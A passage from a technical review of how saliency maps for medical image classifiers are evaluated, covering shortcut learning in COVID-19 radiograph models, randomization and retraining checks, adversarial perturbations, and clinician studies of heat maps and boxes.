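Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the flipped or cropped map of slice *i* and the map computed from the flipped or cropped slice *j*, and *τ* is a constant set to 0.5. In a batch of 16, the penalty is 2.77 if all the similarities are equal. It falls to 1.39 if each map has a similarity of 0.9 with its own counterpart and 0.1 with the rest. The formula doesn't use the tumour outlines, so any improvement in localization is a side effect.

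Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the penalty, dividing the patients into five groups and testing on each group in turn.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% | With |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | With |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | With |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Without |
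| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | With, slightly |

Localization improved for all three types of tumour, but the faithfulness scores did not change consistently. The changes in insertion and deletion scores were also smaller than the typical variation between the five groups of patients, about 0.07, so they may be due to chance. A developer therefore can't infer from a higher hit rate that faithfulness has improved. The experiment used only one network, one saliency method and one random starting point, so it doesn't rule out that the penalty can improve faithfulness.

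*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* showed that the choice of slices in the dataset lets a classifier identify the tumour type from the surrounding anatomy. Better localization could therefore be misleading. If training moved the highlight onto the tumour while the classifier still used the surrounding anatomy, the map would no longer help an auditor find the shortcut.

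The pituitary tumours show how hard the scores are to interpret. Without the penalty, the classifier identified 95% of them, but the map's brightest point was on the tumour in only 7% of cases. Their deletion score was 0.07, by far the best of the three tumour types. The map may have correctly marked bone and tissue near the base of the brain that the classifier used instead of the tumour. Alternatively, the classifier's pituitary score may fall sharply after almost any damage to the slice. The low insertion score, 0.43, fits the second explanation, because it means the classifier needed much of the slice to recognize the type. Removing pixels in a random order would help to decide between the two explanations.

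*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a study of foot ulcers, also reports that Grad-CAM fitted the wound more closely than attention rollout but represented the network's computation less faithfully. The evidence for the claim about faithfulness is weak. A map that ranks the important pixels first should have a higher insertion score than deletion score, but attention rollout's insertion score was lower.

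### COVID-19 classifiers that used marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained a DenseNet-121 the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 positive radiographs came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single US hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also predicted the disease.

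The classifier did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish radiographs also did much worse on images from elsewhere, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with expected gradients, which give a value for every pixel. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that show the patient's left or right side. For some X-rays, the map was brightest at the bottom corners of the image or at the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely check the markers, corners or diaphragm for signs of COVID-19.

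They then tested whether the markers affected the score by swapping them between a positive and a negative radiograph. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. Very few of the random swaps had as large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of radiographs, so they show that the classifier could use the markers but not how much it relied on them in general.

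The maps were less informative about the patient's position. They highlighted the shoulders, but that could mean the classifier used the bones, the soft tissue or the height of the shoulders in the picture. To find out which, DeGrave and colleagues had to compare the two collections of films. They noticed that shoulders tended to reach the top edge in positive films. When they moved a negative patient's shoulders up to that edge, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

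DeGrave and colleagues found further differences with a generative network trained to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as expected for a real disease, but also the markers and the edges of the film. This method can reveal a change spread over the whole image, which a saliency map would show only faintly, if at all. However, it shows differences between the two collections, and the classifier may not use all of them. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through the classifier, which reliably gave them the opposite label.

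Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks could still do both at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier trained at one could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the other.

A saliency map fine enough to pick out wires and annotations, like the finer one in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, can't show that the classifier depended on them. Showing that would require changing the wires and annotations in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

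### What can a precise-looking map show about the model's reasons?

A sharp highlight on a nodule suggests that the classifier used something in that area, but not necessarily the nodule, even if the saliency method did well in a removal test. These tests are usually much coarser than the map. Poolpol and colleagues removed 5% of each MRI scan at a time. On a chest film, 5% is about 7,500 square millimetres, more than 260 times the area of a 6 mm nodule. If one map ranks the nodule highest and the rib beside it second, and another map reverses them, both structures disappear in the first step and the two maps get the same score.

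To find out which structure mattered, a researcher has to change each one separately. For example, they could replace the nodule with normal-looking lung, restore it, and then do the same with an equally large piece of the rib. If only replacing the nodule lowers the score by much more than changing random patches does, the classifier relied on the nodule in that image. Jaheen used a similar replacement to measure how much classifiers relied on lesions in dense breasts. The result depends on how realistic the replacement is.

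Changing one structure at a time can still miss a shortcut. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two numbers, one from the nodule and one from a marker, and both are 0.9. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.9, so a researcher who tried each in turn would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both lowers the score. An auditor who suspects a marker should also remove it together with the disease, and test whether the marker raises the score in patients without the disease.

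## Does the map change when the model or the image changes?

Suppose a hospital replaces its chest radiograph classifier with an equally accurate retrained copy, or X-rays the same patient again ten minutes later. The saliency map should stay where it was if the classifier still relies on the same nodule, and move if it now relies on a rib or a marker. Removal tests don't cover either case, because they delete parts of a single image and leave the model unchanged. Researchers have therefore also compared maps before and after changing the model's weights, its training or the whole image.

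### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights contain everything it learned in training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that looks the same after random numbers replace the weights can't be explaining what the network learned. They randomized the weights one layer at a time, from the layer that produces the scores down towards the image, and made a new map after each step. They compared each new map with the original using rank correlation and several other measures, including structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical images and about 0 for images with nothing in common.

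The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. On a radiograph, such a map would show crisp ribs and vessels whether or not the network had learned anything, and a doctor could easily take the fine lines as a sign that the map was precise.

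Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the map for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognizable bird. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately because the signs of the values changed, but the absolute values remained similar. With a black baseline, bright parts of the image tend to stand out whatever the weights are, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness.

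Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures come from the test images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond mainly to the digit, which is also what a trained network's map should highlight. The two maps would then match even if the method worked correctly. To avoid this, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the sanity check.

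This objection applies to some medical images more than others. A close-up of a skin lesion resembles the single digit, because the lesion is often the only conspicuous thing in the picture. A chest radiograph with a small nodule is more like the pair of photographs, so the objection is less likely to explain why a random network's map matches the trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to show which of two methods is better, since both methods they tested passed on the new tasks.

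The result also depends on how the test is run. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomization, but that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes starting from the top layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check. One of its methods barely responded when the last three layers were random. The paper attributes this to a numerical problem in which gradients grow out of control.

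Grad-CAM has passed the randomization test on recent medical classifiers. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the final layer of their two chest radiograph models, the average rank correlation between the new and original maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the vision transformer. After they also randomized the last block, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.15, respectively.

This test is easy to pass with a DenseNet-121, because randomizing the final layer's weights only changes the proportions in which Grad-CAM adds up the same grids. Suppose one grid responds over a nodule and another over the heart. If the trained weights for "nodule" are 1 and 0, the map marks the nodule, but with random weights of 0.1 and 0.8, it mostly marks the heart. Randomizing the weights would change the map just as much if the classifier had learned to use a lead marker instead of the nodule.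 Passing therefore shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it marks the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

*LAYER* (2025), which estimates how much each layer of tissue contributes to a prediction of low back pain, uses an even weaker version of the check. It reports that average saliency fell significantly when the weights were random, but this doesn't show that the saliency changed position. Jaheen used random networks more informatively, as a control for the finding that maps are worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM maps from the random networks showed no gap between dense and other breasts, so the gap must depend on something the trained classifiers learned and not only on the shape of the lesions or the breast.

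### Training the model again

Training starts from partly random weights and processes the images in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Arun and colleagues, who found that an average of radiologists' markings outscored most saliency methods, also tested whether maps stay similar when a model is retrained. They applied eight methods to chest radiographs from two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one with boxes around pneumonia (14,863 images). Their main classifier was InceptionV3, a convolutional network, and they trained a DenseNet-121 for comparison. All of these networks had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94.

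Arun and colleagues set four criteria, each with a minimum standard:

- *Localization*: the map must have a higher AUPRC than the fixed average of radiologists' markings.
- *Weight sensitivity*: after full randomization, the map must resemble the original less than the maps of two randomly chosen images resemble each other.
- *Repeatability*: the maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks must have an SSIM above 0.5.
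- *Reproducibility*: the maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 must have an SSIM above 0.5.

No method met all four on either collection.

| Method | Criteria met, pneumothorax | Criteria met, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 1: weight sensitivity |
| SmoothGrad | None | 1: weight sensitivity |
| Integrated Gradients | None | None |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | None | 1: weight sensitivity |
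| Grad-CAM | 1: weight sensitivity | 3: all but localization |
| Guided backpropagation | 1: weight sensitivity | 2: weight sensitivity, repeatability |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 2: weight sensitivity, repeatability | 3: all but localization |
| XRAI | 2: localization, repeatability | 3: all but weight sensitivity |

The saliency maps scored lower than networks trained on the radiologists' markings, which are a much higher standard. For pneumothorax, the AUPRC of the saliency methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224, while a U-Net, a network that outlines findings, reached 0.404. For pneumonia, the range was 0.160 to 0.519, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, reached 0.596. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located pneumonia better with random networks than with trained ones, so training does not explain their scores for pneumonia.

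Some of the weight-sensitivity results were very close to the limit for passing. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, and the plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Guided backpropagation passed by 0.004, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it almost unaffected by the weights. In this test, it stayed above the limit until the last layer was randomized. A different set of images could have reversed any of these results.

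XRAI had the best repeatability, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the worst, at 0.176 and 0.270. When XRAI maps from InceptionV3 were compared with those from DenseNet-121, the SSIM was 0.487 for pneumothorax and 0.754 for pneumonia. The U-Nets scored 0.976 for repeatability on pneumothorax, and the RetinaNets scored 0.802 on pneumonia. XRAI was the only saliency method to beat either network, and it did so only on pneumonia.

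But XRAI's repeatability is less impressive than it looks, because on pneumothorax its map for a trained network was more similar to its map for a random network (SSIM 0.814) than the maps for two trained networks were to each other (0.643). XRAI ranks the same set of regions whichever network it explains, which probably accounts for much of the similarity. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would have perfect repeatability and reproducibility. High scores on these two criteria therefore mean little for a method that fails on weight sensitivity.

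Low repeatability can also reflect real differences between the models. One network may have learned to detect a pneumothorax from the edge of the collapsed lung and the other from the chest drain, in which case faithful maps would differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but consider some consistency desirable. SSIM also favours smooth maps over speckled ones, and the limit of 0.5 is just the middle of the scale. The journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), also concludes that every method failed at least one criterion.

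Continued training can also change a map. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes, first training only the final layers and then the earlier ones too. They compared maps from the two stages on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the IoU between the two stages' maps for two methods related to Grad-CAM.

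| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network was InceptionV3 when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 when measured with Grad-CAM++. A developer could therefore make either network look the most stable by reporting only one method. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim of stability should name the saliency method.

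The centre of the saliency moved by an average of 9% to 14% of the image's diagonal, which would be about 50 to 76 mm on the 350 by 430 mm film. That is more than the roughly 30 mm that seems tolerable for directing a doctor's attention. However, the networks' AUROC also rose between the two stages, from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so some of the movement may correctly reflect a change in what they used.

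Retraining can affect research findings too. When Jaheen repeated the Grad-CAM analysis of dense breasts with two more training runs, the adjusted gap in brightness had a standard deviation of 0.19 bits across runs, which is larger than the 0.15-bit gap found in the main analysis. A study based on a single run could have reported a noticeably larger gap or no gap.

### Changing the image on purpose

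Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept the model fixed and changed the image. They made small, calculated alterations to the pixels, intended to be invisible to a radiologist, and recorded how much the prediction and the map changed. Their measure, prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), is the ordinary correlation between the two changes:

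PSC = Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)(*e*ᵢ − *ē*) / √[Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² × Σᵢ (*e*ᵢ − *ē*)²]

Here *d*ᵢ is the change in the prediction for image *i*, *e*ᵢ is the change in its map, and *d̄* and *ē* are the averages. Both changes are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. The divergence between *P* and *Q* is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

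*d* is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, *d* is 0.40 if the probability of atelectasis falls from 67.1% to 2%. PSC is 1 if the map always changes in proportion to the prediction, and 0 if the two changes are unrelated.

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks to recognize five findings and tested seven saliency methods on 202 chest radiographs. To test *sensitivity*, they looked for changes to the radiographs that reversed the prediction but barely changed the map. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, meaning the networks nearly always scored patients without a finding higher than patients with it, yet the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was still 0.76 to 0.88. To test *robustness*, they looked for changes that moved the highlight to a corner of the film without affecting the prediction. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the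 maps' similarity to the originals fell to between 0.32 and 0.54.

They report a PSC of at most 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, though their detailed results reach 0.26 and 0.13. They regard a value above 0.5 as high. The PSC is harder to interpret than the similarity scores because it is a correlation, so it depends on how much the changes vary from image to image. If every alteration reversed the prediction about equally strongly, the PSC could be low even if the map changed a lot each time.

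The result for Grad-CAM seems to conflict with the formula for a network that ends in averaging, where the average of the unclipped map equals *z* − *b*. In one of the examples, a DenseNet-121's probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, which means that *z*, and therefore the average of the unclipped map, fell by 4.6. But Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and software usually rescales what remains so that the brightest cell is red. A map with almost no positive evidence left can therefore look the same as a map with plenty, unless both are drawn on the same fixed colour scale.

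Zhang and colleagues also tested a company's commercial research prototype, without access to its design. They made the altered images using their own networks and ran them through the prototype. Its AUROC fell by 8.6% on average over four findings, while the SSIM of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is weaker evidence than the results for their own networks, because a modest fall in AUROC suggests that many predictions changed little, and their maps should have stayed the same. But in the four cases they illustrate, the probability changed greatly while the map changed only slightly.

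To check that the alterations were hard to see, the researchers showed two radiologists 270 pairs of original and altered films and asked which film was altered. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right for 44.8% of the pairs, and the one with two years was right for 23.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the first result fits the claim that the alterations were invisible. The second fits less well, because someone who picks the wrong film in about three out of four pairs can apparently see a difference but misinterprets it, unless unanswered pairs counted as errors.

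The researchers deliberately designed all these alterations as worst cases. The results show that a map or a prediction can change without the other changing, which matters if someone might tamper with images. How often this happens with ordinary radiographs remains unclear from these tests, because random noise is very unlikely to match a pattern calculated to mislead a particular network.

### Ordinary variation

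Two radiographs of the same patient differ slightly in noise, position and exposure. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and two colleagues at the FDA propose that developers should first check whether an explanation stays consistent under such changes. They demonstrated the check on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion, by varying the radiation dose and rotating the image. The model's accuracy remained stable, but the similarity between its maps varied notably.

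This was a demonstration rather than a full test. The model was a detector trained on marked lesions, and the two saliency methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, are less common than Grad-CAM. One illustrated rotation was 50 degrees, far more than a technician would normally allow. The results for radiation dose are more relevant because dose differs between machines and hospitals.

*CAMEO* (2026), which describes a way to train fairer classifiers for skin conditions, measured how noise too faint to see affects saliency maps. Over 3,000 photographs, the Grad-CAM maps made with and without the noise had an average SSIM of 0.758, and 24.8% of the images fell below 0.7, the paper's limit for a stable map. Arun and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps of unrelated radiographs had an average SSIM of 0.435 or 0.542, depending on the collection. The comparison is rough because SSIM depends on the type of image,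 but it suggests that the noise visibly changed the maps but left them recognizable. In a further 52% of the photographs, more than 40% of the saliency lay in the border of the image, so a stable map can still highlight the wrong place.

Because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, a small change in its values can move the brightest point a long way. If two neighbouring cells have values of 5.0 and 4.9, a little noise can reverse their order, and the brightest point then jumps 35 mm across the film or 43 mm down it. The map as a whole would hardly change and its SSIM would stay high, but a doctor who looks only at the brightest point would search a different part of the lung. Scanning the same patients twice and measuring how many millimetres the brightest point moves would therefore be more useful to a hospital than an SSIM.

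### When two methods disagree

A doctor could also compare maps from different methods for the same image and model. Elangovan and Ting cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, reports an average IoU of 0.63 between Grad-CAM and LIME, 0.57 between Grad-CAM and SHAP, and 0.54 between LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM agreed better with the experts' markings of the parasites (0.79 and 0.73 for the two species) than with either of the other methods.

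Two methods can have an IoU of about 0.5 even when both locate the same finding. On the chest film, an average LIME superpixel has twice the area of a Grad-CAM cell. If each method marked only the unit that contained the nodule, and the cell lay entirely inside the superpixel, the IoU would be 0.5.

Chapagai and colleagues compared methods by how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. For DenseNet-121, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and SHAP was 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital, but LIME's correlation with the other two was only 0.06 to 0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both (0.08 to 0.22). These figures don't measure whether the maps marked the same place, because two maps could be equally concentrated on the chest while one highlighted the left lung and the other the right.

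Suppose Grad-CAM highlights a nodule and Integrated Gradients highlights the lead marker in the corner. One or both maps may be wrong, or each may be partly right if the classifier used both the nodule and the marker. The doctor can't conclude that the score is wrong, because the score is the same whichever map the software displays. The malaria study proposes sending cases with poor agreement between maps to a person for review. This is sensible, but it catches errors only if the model is wrong more often when its maps disagree, and the overlap scores don't measure that.

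Agreement between methods is not strong evidence either. On a DenseNet-121, for instance, a class activation map that matches the Grad-CAM map confirms nothing, because the two calculations are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues found that several methods could agree and still all misrepresent the prediction. Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion would be more informative, since occlusion doesn't use gradients, but both could still highlight the nodule and miss a marker that the classifier also relied on.

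When maps disagree, keeping the one that looks most plausible can mislead a doctor. If three independent maps each had a 10% chance of landing on the nodule by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 27%. A doctor who chose that map would conclude that the classifier had found the nodule, even though the doctor had picked the map because it matched their own judgment. It would be safer to treat the location as unknown and examine the whole film.

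## Do maps help clinicians catch errors and diagnose better?

Researchers can test, without involving doctors, whether some measurable property of a saliency map predicts that the model's output is wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues ran such a test on their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer, both trained on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They applied the models to 25,554 other radiographs from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of a radiograph and a finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

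Both models still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but the score thresholds chosen at the NIH did not transfer, so doctors there would have needed a warning. DenseNet-121 flagged 42% of the NIH radiographs with edema (fluid in the lung tissue) but less than 1% of those at Stanford. Depending on the model and hospital, 47% to 66% of all flags were wrong.

### Do wrong flags have different maps?

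Chapagai and colleagues gave each map the chest score described earlier, which they call anatomical enrichment. If *S*(*p*) is the map's brightness at pixel *p*, the score is

*E* = [Σ *S*(*p*) over the chest / Σ *S*(*p*) over the whole image] / (area of the chest / area of the image)

For example, if the chest fills 60% of a film and contains 90% of the saliency, *E* is 1.5. The chest region includes the lungs, the heart and a small margin. On average, it contained at least 96% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal.

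Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps for correct flags are more concentrated on the chest than maps for wrong flags.
- At a new hospital, adding enrichment to the model's own confidence helps to detect errors.

They measured confidence by how far the model's score *p* lies from the threshold *t*, on a logarithmic scale:

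*m* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)]

With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.9 has a margin of 3.0 and a score of 0.35 has a margin of 0.2. The researchers combined the margin with how much the score changed when they mirrored the radiograph, then tested whether adding enrichment improved this combination.

DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and were not more concentrated for any finding. The transformer's maps were more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A hospital could therefore use maps to notice that its images differ from the training images, but not to tell whether the model's outputs have become less reliable.

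The table shows how well each measure separated correct flags from wrong ones. The first three columns of results are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two show how much the AUROC changed when the researchers added enrichment to the combined confidence measure.

| Hospital | Margin, DenseNet-121 | Enrichment, DenseNet-121 | Enrichment, transformer | Change from adding enrichment, DenseNet-121 | The same, transformer |
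|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.524 | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.536 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.522 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

Enrichment performed close to chance everywhere except with DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still performed better. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment for either model at any hospital.

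Confidence was only a modest guide to which flags were wrong. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. The share was 42% in the half with the largest margins and 50% in the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, keeping only the half with the highest enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### A warning sign that reversed between hospitals

Adding enrichment made error detection worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness was the reverse of that at the NIH. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the formula fitted there treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct. When the researchers refitted the formula with labels from Hanoi, it treated concentration as a sign of correctness, but the 0.009 gain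 in error detection could still have been due to chance.

Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.6 and every map for thickening of the lung's lining has 1.5. If both kinds of flag are equally common, and 70% of the heart flags and 30% of the thickening flags are correct at one hospital, enrichment predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. If the percentages are swapped at another hospital, the AUROC is 0.30. But the map doesn't help a doctor at either hospital decide whether a particular heart flag is correct. In the real data, enrichment in DenseNet-121's maps had a median AUROC within individual findings of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

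### Why a false alarm can have a convincing map

Suppose a patient has an old lung scar that resembles a nodule. The network responds to the scar with a high nodule score, and the map highlights the scar just as it would a real nodule. The map is faithful, because the scar did produce the score. A more precise map would mark the scar's location more exactly, but it wouldn't show that the classifier had mistaken a scar for a nodule. A doctor has to discover that by examining the radiograph.

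DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest when the model had missed a finding than when it had correctly reported none. Often the evidence for the missed finding was strong but the score fell just below the threshold. The margin already identified such cases better than the map did. With local labels, though, enrichment improved detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and new hospital. Doctors would benefit only if the software processed maps for findings it had not flagged.

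The study tested only one summary of each map, enrichment, which doesn't distinguish a highlight on a nodule from one on the heart or the opposite lung, although a doctor would. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags had an enrichment below 1, so a doctor who relied on highlights outside the chest as a warning would almost never get one. A finer measure might do better. The NIH labels are also noisy, and some of the "wrong" flags there were probably real findings. Label noise can't explain the Stanford result, though, because radiologists supplied those labels.

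*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* offers a more optimistic view of judging maps by eye. Its classifier distinguishes phyllodes tumours, which are rare, from common benign lumps on ultrasound. The article reports that maps for correct predictions focused on important features inside the lesion, while maps for wrong ones highlighted those features poorly. The researchers therefore told radiologists to doubt a prediction if the highlight extended past the tumour's edge or the map was mostly blue. One senior radiologist's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% with the software, but the radiologists saw the predictions as well as the maps, so this doesn't show that the rule helped.

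### Do clinicians notice when a map exposes a bad model?

Chapagai and colleagues did not use human readers, and a doctor may notice things that a formula misses. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the models and heat maps they used.

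The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest radiograph, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with scores from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three with scores from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the participants saw a heat map with each score.

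Without AI, they were correct 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

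In one example, the biased model's map highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density suggests old age, in a patient who did not have pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both what a heat map is meant to tell them and what a particular one shows. Sharper maps would not have solved that problem. The participants were general hospital clinicians, so radiologists might have done better. The written survey also lacked some of the checks of a real ward.

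### Marks that make advice more persuasive

A mark in the right place can help a doctor, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. In another US experiment, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was correct for six radiographs and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the suspicious area, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's radiograph.

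| Measure | Box on the radiograph | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

The benefit with correct advice was statistically significant, but the small difference with wrong advice was not. Physicians with boxes also moved towards the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these physicians relied on the advice more without checking it. Because every participant saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether a box is better than advice alone.

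Two of the radiographs illustrate the benefit and the risk. When the tool correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of the readings with a box were correct, compared with 46% of those with an example. A fracture is easy to overlook but fairly easy to recognize once someone points to it. When the tool wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal radiograph, 6 of 28 physicians with a box rejected the advice and gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with an example. Each radiograph had too few readings to establish a difference on its own.

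The experiment also varied the precision of the boxes, but together with the tool's displayed confidence. The radiologists who prepared the explanations drew tighter boxes when that confidence was at least 80%. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologist physicians only at high confidence and clearly helped radiologists only at low confidence. Less specialized doctors may need tighter boxes, or they may have responded to the higher percentage.

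In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD*, three radiologists read chest radiographs first with boxes from detection software and later without them. The table shows their accuracy when the boxes were right and when the software had missed a finding.

| Radiologist | Correct boxes: without display | Correct boxes: with display | Missed finding: without display | Missed finding: with display |
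|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 99.0% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 63.5% | 85.4% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

All three readers did better with correct boxes. Memory can't explain this, because they read the films with boxes first, so remembering the films would have helped them in the later session, without boxes. But the second radiologist apparently took a film without a box to be normal. The figures imply that the display missed findings on about 12 films, of which this radiologist got eight right without the display and two with it.

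The preprint *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) also gives results for films on which the software had both missed a finding and drawn a false box. The second radiologist's accuracy on these films fell from 62.5% to 16.7% with the display, while the other two scored the same with and without it. Three readers are too few to show how common such reliance is, but averaging their scores would have hidden that the drop came from one reader.

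### Is a box better than a heat map?

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compares heat maps with boxes and text. Physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best type, a box with a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all types, about half of the physicians trusted the incorrect AI diagnoses.

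This is weak evidence for boxes over heat maps. With only two cases per display, one difficult radiograph could change the ranking. The best display also included a report, so its advantage may have come from the text instead of the sharper mark.

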